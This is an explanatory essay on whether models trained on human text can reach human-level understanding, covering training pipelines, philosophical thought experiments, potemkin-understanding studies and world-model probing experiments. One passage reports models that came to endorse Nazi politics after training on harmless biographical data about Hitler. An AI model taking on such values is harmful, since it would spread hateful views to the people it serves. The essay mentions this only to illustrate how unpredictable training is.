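# Can AI trained on human output reach human-level understanding, and what would AI built on a theory of intelligence require?

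## How today's models are made, and the hope for something better understood

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its abilities come from training rather than hand-written rules. OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series are the best-known examples. Each model contains a neural network, which is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does roughly what its developers want.

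People wrote much of the material used to train today's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text. A statistical copy is a system whose abilities come mainly from fitting a model to records of human output. Researchers disagree about how capable such a copy can become and whether anything could replace it. Some hope for an understanding-based successor, an AI designed from a theory of intelligence. Such a theory would be a compact account of how intelligent behaviour comes about, good enough to predict or design it.

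The leading AI companies disclose little about how they train their models. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to work out which OpenAI models descend from which. OpenAI keeps this secret, and the group describes its answer as a best guess. The fullest public record of the whole training process is of a smaller system, Olmo 3, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in order.

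### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developers start with random weights and feed the network a passage of text. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual next token a little more probable, and repeats this with more text. For Olmo 3, the text consisted of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar material. The first phase of pretraining for the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, took about six weeks on a cluster that grew from 512 to 1,024 specialised chips.

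The quantity that this procedure drives down is the prediction loss. Write *p* for the true probabilities with which the source of the text continues a passage, and *q* for the model's. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

$x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same objective with the sign reversed, as a log-likelihood to maximise.

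Adding and subtracting $\log_2 p$ inside the average splits the loss in two:

$$L(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p\right]}_{\text{entropy of the source}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p}{q}\right]}_{\text{divergence of the model from the source}}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable people's writing is even to someone who knows the true probabilities, so training cannot lower it. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

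Suppose people continue a certain sentence one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time. A model that predicts 90/10 has a loss of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, all of it entropy. A model that predicts 50/50 has a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.531 is divergence. An overconfident model that predicts 99/1 has a loss of 0.677 bits, because a tenth of the time it gave the actual continuation a probability of only 1%. So the best prediction matches the split among the writers. The formula doesn't measure truth, so even if the rarer continuation is a mistake, a perfect predictor will give it a probability of 10%.

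OpenAI published its own record of this number in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the loss of the company's pretrained models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training (he reports it as "log-perplexity", another name for the same average). According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and around 0.76 at a recent milestone. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code, so nobody knows how much of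 the 0.76 is divergence that training could still remove.

### What a minimal loss would guarantee

If the divergence did reach zero, the model's continuations would have the same statistics as the source's. Because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the match would extend to entire documents. On text like the training text, no statistical test could distinguish the model's writing from the mixed output of the original writers.

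But the loss is an average over contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs. A context that the source never produces has no weight, so a model with a perfect score may do anything there. Rare contexts have almost no weight. If a model's predictions are off by 10 bits, a gross error, in one context out of a million, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits, and no developer would notice. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions in situations unlike the training data, which are called out of distribution. When a model does behave sensibly in them, as it often does, the reason has to be how the network generalises.

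The formula also doesn't specify how a model arrives at its predictions. In the 90/10 example, a table of counts reaches 0.469 bits, and so does a program that works out what the sentence is about and what its readers would expect. A person who produced one of those continuations may have had reasons that neither the table nor the program contains. A plain table of counts wouldn't work at the scale of trillions of tokens, because most long passages occur only once, so a network with a good score must have learned some regularities. Experiments are needed to determine which regularities it learned and whether they resemble the ones in a human head.

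### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and use

A freshly pretrained model continues documents, so when given a question, it may well answer, or it may add four more questions, as in an exam paper. Later stages of training make it usable.

For Olmo 3 the next step was midtraining, another 100 billion tokens with the same objective but a richer mixture of mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs, and some examples of instructions and written-out reasoning. Then came supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example conversations and train it to produce the assistant's side. Fine-tuning uses the same prediction loss as pretraining, restricted to the assistant's tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists this objective in its account of taking a one-billion-weight model from the previous Olmo generation through the later stages. Supervised fine-tuning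 is imitation learning in the strict sense, because it trains a system to produce what a demonstrator would have produced in the same situation. The demonstrator need not be a person, and Ettinger and colleagues included synthetic examples with long reasoning traces.

The next stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The copying is already selective at this stage, though every answer still comes from outside the model.

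Reinforcement learning gives the model no example to imitate. In the kind that matters most for current systems, a program sets the reward by checking whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, describes two workloads, a generator that has the model attempt problems and a trainer that updates the weights on those attempts. In the version that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* lists, the trainer compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success gets a score of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The trainer then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less so. A small penalty for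 drifting from the starting model limits the changes.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The Olmo developers therefore discarded problems that the model already solved too reliably. For the same reason, reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes gets things right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, a Chinese open model, but failed entirely on Meta's Llama. The *Guide* attributes the difference to habits such as checking one's own work, which Qwen had already picked up in midtraining and Llama had not.

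Other developers repeat the cycle. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made this kind of training famous, went through two rounds of fine-tuning, each followed by reinforcement learning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training. In the second round of fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a selection of its own best outputs.

Current frontier systems are no longer trained only by imitation. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI states that its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, learn to reason through reinforcement learning. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its current flagship, OpenAI attributes the model's abilities to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. The research institute Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks,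 has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. OpenAI's loss figures also fit this pattern. Its pretrained models got better at prediction only slowly between 2022 and early 2026, while the systems that users saw improved faster and faster.

Both comparisons are imperfect. The speed-up in Epoch AI's index began in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model was released, and a small drop in loss may bring a large gain in ability. Still, GPT-5 is a concrete example, which Epoch AI believes outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training.

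The copy still matters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of data for everything after midtraining in the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the total. Data is a poor measure of effort here, because reinforcement learning generates its own text. The later stages of the 32-billion-weight model took about 9 of 56 days, and the developers then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on a smaller cluster. In experiments with much smaller models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew from about 20% at 50 million weights to about 28% at 680 million. Whether that trend continues up to frontier size is unknown. On present evidence, today's models can fairly be described as statistical copies that trial and error has altered,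 sometimes a great deal.

After training, the developers fix the weights and deploy the model. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, and nothing a user tells it changes its weights. It can use new information in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but it retains nothing from that text once the text is removed. This process does not include continual learning, in which a model keeps the knowledge and skills it gains during use.

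### The hope, as Davis put it

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes in ordinary prose the character it wants its models to have. The company uses the text in training. The essayist Zack M. Davis found this hard to take in. In *What Even Is This Timeline* (2026), he argues that a serious plan for alignment (making an AI's aims match those of the people it serves) would rest on "a deep mechanistic understanding of both intelligence and human values". The people carrying it out would know what each part of the human brain does and how the parts combine, and could write code that did the same cognitive work in a purer form.

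Davis grants that this sounds impossibly ambitious, and says it sounded that way fifteen years ago too. Since then, he says, capable machines have arrived without it. The field "got really skilled at wielding gradient methods for statistical data modeling." Developers pick a flexible architecture, use a great deal of computing power to fit it to data, and get a component that handles tasks resembling the data. He thinks nobody knows anything important about the theory that Ray Solomonoff didn't know in the 1960s. Solomonoff, a mathematician, defined an ideal form of prediction in which every computer program that fits the observations counts as a hypothesis and shorter programs get more weight.

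This last claim is provocative, and the past decade's research on trained networks gives some grounds to contest it. The rest of the complaint is harder to dismiss, partly because Davis concedes so much. He accepts that fitting a model to the internet has given it extensive latent knowledge of people, language and morality. A prose description of good character has any chance of working only because of that knowledge. A builder who can't define kindness can still refer to it if the model has already absorbed millions of descriptions of kind people. In his follow-up, *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, Davis doubts that the model's concepts match human ones closely enough to remain reliable under a powerful search for whatever scores best by them.

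His sentence expresses two wishes, one for a theory of intelligence and one for a theory of human values. People could have the first without the second, and would then know how to build a capable machine but not what goals to give it. A long reply beneath the follow-up rejects even the first wish, arguing that no compact theory of intelligence exists. The practical reason for wanting one is largely safety, since it is hard to vouch for a machine whose workings nobody can explain.

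### Two senses of understanding

People arguing about this subject often switch between two kinds of understanding. The system's understanding is the AI's own grasp of its subject matter, such as algebra, chess or what a customer means. The builders' understanding is their grasp of why the AI works and what it will do. Either can exist without the other.

Computer algebra systems such as Maxima, which mathematicians have used for decades, show that people can understand a program that has no understanding of its own. Given $(x^2-1)/(x-1)$, the program factors the numerator, cancels and returns $x+1$. This simplification is questionable because the original expression has no value at $x=1$ and the simplified one does. Its developers can identify the rule that caused the problem because they wrote the rules for each step. The program has no notion of what $x$ stands for or why anyone would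 want the answer.

Recent language models come close to the reverse case. The Hindustan Times reports OpenAI's claim that at a loss of around 0.76 its models began to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics with some consistency. That is at least a working command of mathematics that few people have, though philosophers can dispute whether it amounts to understanding. The models' makers have a much weaker grasp of how this ability arises. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that his field's various methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", the training of a predictor.

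Developers still choose some training settings by trial and error. To fine-tune Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates side by side for 36 hours and kept the best. They explain that theory for the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, is not yet good enough to predict the right settings. Developers also can't always predict what a model will learn. Davis mentions models that were trained on harmless biographical facts about Hitler, with no political content, and ended up endorsing Nazi politics.

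The builders of today's models know the architecture, the objective and the data, because they chose all three. But they lack an explanation of how those choices produce a model's particular abilities and dispositions. A theory of intelligence would have to supply that explanation.

What would a machine have to do, or contain, to count as understanding something? Does learning to predict text produce a world model, an internal structure that represents how some part of the world is organized and how it changes, or only a vast stock of associations? Can a model trained to imitate people surpass them? Can it learn a new concept as a person does, from a few examples and permanently? Does a compact theory of intelligence exist? If so, what would an AI built on it have to provide that today's systems don't? Which line of research is most likely to lead to such an AI: the mathematics of ideal agents,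 the study of trained networks, the study of brains and of learning from experience, or the construction of systems that state their theories explicitly?

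## What it would mean for a machine to understand

A 2022 survey asked researchers in natural-language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who answered, 51% said yes and 49% said no. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites this result in its review of the dispute. One camp points to models' performance on tests of reading and inference, where the best already matched people. The other thinks that predicting words teaches a system the form of language but not what it is about, so that a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt one.

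The review's claims about particular models are out of date, but the disagreement has lasted because part of it is about what "understand" means. Two people could therefore agree on everything a model does and everything inside it, and still disagree about whether it understands.

### Four accounts of understanding

The newest attempt to sort out the meanings comes from a group based mostly at Princeton. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, a review published in 2026, ask that every claim name a system and a target. A model might understand English grammar and not grief, and "the system" might mean the bare model or the model together with its tools. They offer a menu of accounts and don't choose among them. To compare the accounts, they imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of real measurements and gets 83%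 of a test right. EQUATION computes

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the strength of gravity. It ignores air resistance and gets only 76%. Which program understands falling objects better?

On the ability account, a system understands a subject if it performs well at the tasks the subject involves, whatever goes on inside it. LOOK-UP wins on the test as given. But people who hold this view usually care about new cases too, and LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that isn't in its table. The account's weak point is inferring a general ability from a finite set of results, especially when developers have tuned a system to the test.

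On the structure account, a system understands a subject if it contains a representation whose parts relate to one another as the parts of the subject do, and if that representation drives its behaviour. Such a representation is roughly what researchers mean by a world model. EQUATION qualifies because it contains the dependence of distance on time. The account includes the condition about behaviour because few people would credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if she kept misapplying it, even if a scan found the law encoded in her brain. Researchers still have to say which structures count, and their methods for finding them are unreliable.

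On the link account, a system's words or internal states are about a thing only if the right causal history connects them to it. An image classifier's output "class 949" refers to strawberries because people photographed strawberries and labelled the pictures. Chen and colleagues treat this link as a requirement that can be added to either of the other accounts. Philosophers disagree about how direct the link must be. Some accept a causal chain that runs through the people who wrote the training text, while others insist that the system must have senses, a body or an intention to communicate.

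The explanation account, which the review credits to the philosopher James Woodward, says that understanding something means being able to answer "what if things had been different?" An object dropped on Earth falls 19.6 metres in two seconds. On the Moon, where *g* is about 1.62 instead of 9.8, it would fall 3.2 metres. Doubling its mass would change neither figure, air resistance aside. To answer such questions correctly, a system has to know which quantities affect the distance. Strictly, this is an ability, but it is hard to see how a system could have it across a wide range of questions without some matching internal structure. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) proposes a similar test for explanations, which count as grounded if they track the causal structure that interventions reveal. By the what-if test, a model's builders understand it to the extent that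 they can say how it would have behaved on a different input or after different training.

Some philosophers add that understanding requires conscious experience, at least for subjects such as love or grief. Nobody has an accepted way to measure experience in a machine, so engineers can't currently use this requirement.

### Searle's room

Philosophers have tested these accounts on imaginary cases, the best known of which is the Chinese room. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) presented it in response to programs by the computer scientist Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. Some researchers said such programs literally understood the stories.

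Searle's argument starts by supposing that running a suitable program is enough to understand Chinese. Anyone who runs that program must then understand Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, then imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English for matching symbols to symbols. By following the rules he runs the program, and his replies look like those of a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough.

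The best reply is that Searle looks for understanding in the wrong place. The man in the room does the job of a computer's processor. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. That system could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a brain can even though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. Defenders of the reply think his head would then hold two unconnected bodies of knowledge, so that he could use one to discuss the stories in Chinese and the other to say truthfully, in English, that he knew no Chinese.

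The systems reply blocks the inference that the room doesn't understand because the man doesn't. But it gives no positive reason to believe that the room understands, so it won't persuade anyone who finds that idea absurd. Searle's argument matters less to the prospects of AI than its fame suggests. He allows that a machine with the causal powers of a brain could understand, and denies only that a program alone could supply those powers. The argument also assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so it sets no limit on what a program can do. It is consistent with a program that makes scientific discoveries by manipulating symbols.

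### Block's table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written a table of every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. To reply, the machine finds an entry that begins exactly like the conversation so far and prints the next line. Block's argument has three premises: the table is possible in principle, because the number of possible conversations of limited length is finite; the machine would talk as well as an intelligent person; and it has no intelligence of its own, because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. It follows that conversing well isn't enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its behaviour matters too.

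This is a direct objection to the ability account, because the table can answer even new questions if it already contains them. The usual reply is that such a table would be too large to exist. Suppose that only ten words would be sensible at each point in a conversation. A conversation of 80 words then has 10<sup>80</sup> versions, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, and an hour of talk runs to thousands of words. A real machine that converses well has to produce replies that nobody stored, and it can do that only by compressing, that is, by exploiting regularities in the language and its subject matter. Today's models have to compress too. The larger version of Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 184 tokens of text per weight, far too many for it to store the text word for word.

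Block can accept all this, because his conclusion is about what intelligence is and requires only that such a machine be possible. The reply still works as a point about evidence, because when a machine of realistic size does well on a wide range of new questions, we can infer that it isn't a lookup table.

We can't infer from a model's efficient compression of its data that it found the right regularities. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an early language model that scored almost as well as people on a test of choosing which of two statements fits an argument. Certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When researchers altered the items to remove that clue, BERT's score fell to about chance. It had compressed the test very efficiently by learning clues that had little to do with the arguments.

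### Bender and Koller's octopus

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about language models. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting how one person will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

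The argument behind the story is that meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey about the world, which lies outside language. The octopus observes only the expressions. Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it, so the octopus hasn't learned what the words mean.

The weak premise is that the messages contain only one side. People on the islands write as they do because of what happens there. If storms knock coconuts down, messages about storms will tend to come before messages about fallen coconuts, and a predictor that learns this pattern has learned something true about the islands. With enough messages, it could work out which places are close together, what floats and what people eat. The octopus may also do better on the link account than it seems to. Chen and colleagues report the view that a model's word "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon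 because the model has a causal connection to writers who were connected to him, and nobody alive today has a more direct link.

Text still leaves things out, such as what its writers found too obvious to mention. A pattern of relations may also fit more than one world. If the islanders describe which landmark lies between which others, the messages fit the real island and its mirror image equally well. How much this matters depends on how much structure training extracts, which researchers can investigate by experimenting on networks. Many current systems also train on images, call external tools, and get rewards from programs that check whether their code runs, so the argument applies less well to them than to the models of 2020.

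### Potemkin understanding

None of these cases is a measurement. The best-known attempt at one, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), asks when an exam designed for people is a fair test of a model. An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, but it works on people because they misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake.

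They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text *x* as valid (1) or invalid (0). Write $f^*$ for the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ for all the interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Rightarrow \ f = f^*$$

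A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore understands the concept. The same may not be true of a model, because its interpretation may lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. A model that answers the questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept has potemkin understanding, a term taken from the sham villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it, since a correct definition would normally show that a person understands the concept. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples fit a concept, write examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. GPT-4o correctly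 explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to complete a verse in it, then correctly said that its own lines didn't rhyme.

When the models gave a correct definition, they still misclassified about 28% of the examples and failed at 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues report the classification failure rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that 1 would represent guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at writing, with a 23% failure rate, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%.

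In the study, models also judged examples they had produced themselves. Once the same doubling is undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in under 2%. More consistent models didn't always use concepts correctly more often. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 but failed 52% of the editing tasks, while V3 failed 36%.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also recite definitions they can't apply and that the study has no human baseline. Both points are fair, and they undermine the claim that no human would give this combination of answers, which the study supports only with examples. But the error rates still show that a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that it could use the concept, however students would have scored.

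### Tests on newer models

All seven models are now well out of date, a common problem in academic testing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of this problem, warns that a finding about an old model isn't false just because the model is old. Several teams have looked for the same gap in newer systems.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The ordinary task is to apply the rule to a new grid, and the models did this correctly 63–89% of the time. Each model also had to write the rule as a program, spot pairs that break it, invent a pair that follows it, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. Models got all five of these tasks right on only 21–58% of the puzzles, and on 1–8% of a set of 50 newly made ones.

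Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to succeed at every task. A model that succeeds at each of five independent tasks 80% of the time will succeed at all five only 33% of the time. The models did better than this calculation predicts, by 7 to 19 points on the older puzzles, because a puzzle that is easy in one format tends to be easy in the others. A fairer comparison held the number of attempts fixed. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed in full, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks and in 20.2% of trials with five attempts at a single task, a real but modest difference. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and nobody has formally measured how hard people find the new puzzles. Beger and colleagues kept a puzzle if at least one teammate other than its author could solve it.

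The gap varies a lot by subject. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model identified what a character in a story knew or believed 99.4% of the time. But it correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that depended on this, about what the character would do and whether the behavior was reasonable. On another benchmark of the same kind, the gap never exceeded 8.5 points. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, keeps the required knowledge fixed while making it progressively harder to apply. From the easiest level to the hardest, the share of three Korean models' errors that came from failing to apply the knowledge, rather than lacking it, rose from 37% to 77%.

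*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct algorithm but fail to follow it step by step, and notes that running the algorithm in an ordinary code interpreter solves this. Whether such a model understands the procedure depends on what we count as the system, as it did in Searle's room. This may not matter to a customer who gets the right answer, but it should matter to someone who wants to predict how the model will behave without the interpreter.

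### A working standard

A usable standard for judging whether an AI has reached human-level understanding of a subject has five requirements, each set at the level of a person who knows the subject well.

1. Transfer to new cases. The system applies what it knows to situations unlike its training data, including ones where a once-reliable cue now points the wrong way. BERT failed this as soon as the word "not" stopped helping.
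2. Correct counterfactuals. It can say what would change if some condition were different, and what would stay the same.
3. Consistency. Its definitions, judgements, examples and corrections all express the same concept.
4. Learning from few examples. It picks up a new concept from about as many cases as a person would need.
5. Detecting its own errors. It finds the mistakes in its own work without a hint, and leaves the correct parts alone.

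Most of these come from what cognitive scientists say about people. Mitchell and Krakauer say that people need little data to understand something and rely on compact causal models, which let them generalise, reason about counterfactuals and explain themselves to others.

A system has to meet all five, because each is easy to meet in a way that shows no understanding. Consistency is the clearest case, since a system can be reliably wrong. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the models averaged 0.89 when they had given one example of a concept and 0.60 when they had given a list. In a medical comparison, the more consistent models were also more likely to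 repeat mistakes that doctors had confirmed. That link is tentative because it rests on only ten models, and it disappeared when the researchers compared concepts within a single model. Similarly, a system can catch every error by flagging everything. The models tested on PotARCin's newly made puzzles had the opposite fault, accepting between 47% and 71% of the wrong answers that people had constructed.

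The standard is behavioural, so it does not settle Searle's question, and Block's table would meet most of it if the table could exist. It also does not require a link between words and things, except where lacking one leads to wrong answers. These omissions are acceptable here because the question is what AI can be made to do. Inner structure still matters as evidence, because tests cannot cover every situation a deployed system will meet, and knowing how the system reaches its answers is the best guide to what it will do in situations the tests missed.

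## Whether predicting text produces a model of the world

Many researchers think that a network can't become very good at predicting text without representing what the text is about. In the written record of a chess game, for example, knowing where the pieces are rules out most continuations, so a network trained to predict the record might learn to keep track of the board. If the same happens with ordinary writing, pretraining gives a model some knowledge of people, places and physics, organised roughly as those things are in the world. That would meet much of what the structure account requires for understanding.

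Good prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned how the world works. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games. They proved that a model has recovered all of such a world's states and rules if it is exactly right, after every possible sequence, about which tokens can come next. But a model that is almost always right may have recovered nothing. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks any column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. So researchers have to look inside the network, or test it on something harder than predicting the next token.

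### Reading and editing a network's state

Each layer of a network turns text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts some fact about the world from those numbers. Researchers run many texts through the network, record the activations, and train the probe on cases where they already know the answer. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain the information, though the network might not use it. A powerful probe may also compute much of the answer itself.

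An intervention is stronger evidence. Researchers change the activations until the probe reads a different fact, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match the new fact. If it does, the representation helps cause the output rather than merely correlating with it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of squares in order, without the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello, a new disc flips the opposing discs it traps, so a square can change colour many times and the move list doesn't directly show what is on each square. After training, the model's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any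 games that open on square C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which memorised games can't explain.

Their best probe misjudged 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe misjudged 26.2% in a network with random weights, so the probe alone can't explain the low error. Simpler, linear probes never got below 20%, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then reported a linear representation in the same network. Linear probes work much better when the pieces are labeled as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, rather than as black or white.

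Li and colleagues intervened by changing the internal representation of a single square, for example from white to black, and then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They counted every legal move the model missed and every illegal move it predicted as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position on 1,000 positions that could arise in play and 0.06 on 1,000 that could not. Without the edit, the averages against the same boards were 2.68 and 2.59. The results on impossible positions are the most persuasive, because no game in the training data could have contained those positions.

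Othello-GPT therefore represented the board state and used it to predict moves. But Othello was a favourable case, because the board has 64 squares, the training data covered them evenly, and whether a move is legal can depend on any square.

### A street map from taxi directions

Vafa and colleagues asked the same question about Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, wrote each route as a list of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction. They trained one network on only the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to roughly imitate traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

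All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. For pairs of points that had not appeared together in its training data, the first network gave the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, should allow exactly the same continuations, so a network with a coherent map would treat them alike. The third column of the table below shows each network's score on this test, where a perfect map would score 1. The remaining columns show the share of complete routes that were valid when the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

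| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same-place score | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's directions. Even for the network trained on random wanderings, the map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map stayed much closer to the real one, so a few slips by a network with a good map would not explain these flaws.

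The third network saw the most data, but that probably doesn't fully explain its advantage. The second network was just as large and had 14 times as much text as the first, yet it did no better. Random wanderings take a driver to places that a sensible route avoids, so the training data include recoveries from odd positions. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games kept playing legally after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Most human writing is more like the championship games, since people write with a purpose and leave out what they would never do.

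The architecture matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with 48 layers instead of 12 but about the same number of weights, and reported substantial gains from the extra depth. It also changed the test so that no trip required longer planning than those in the training data. So some of the original incoherence may have come from shallow networks or failures of planning rather than from prediction itself.

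### Orbits without gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, because he had worked out the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the orbit by a force between the planet and the sun,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems and asked whether it had got as far as Newton. Its predictions of position were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error at all).

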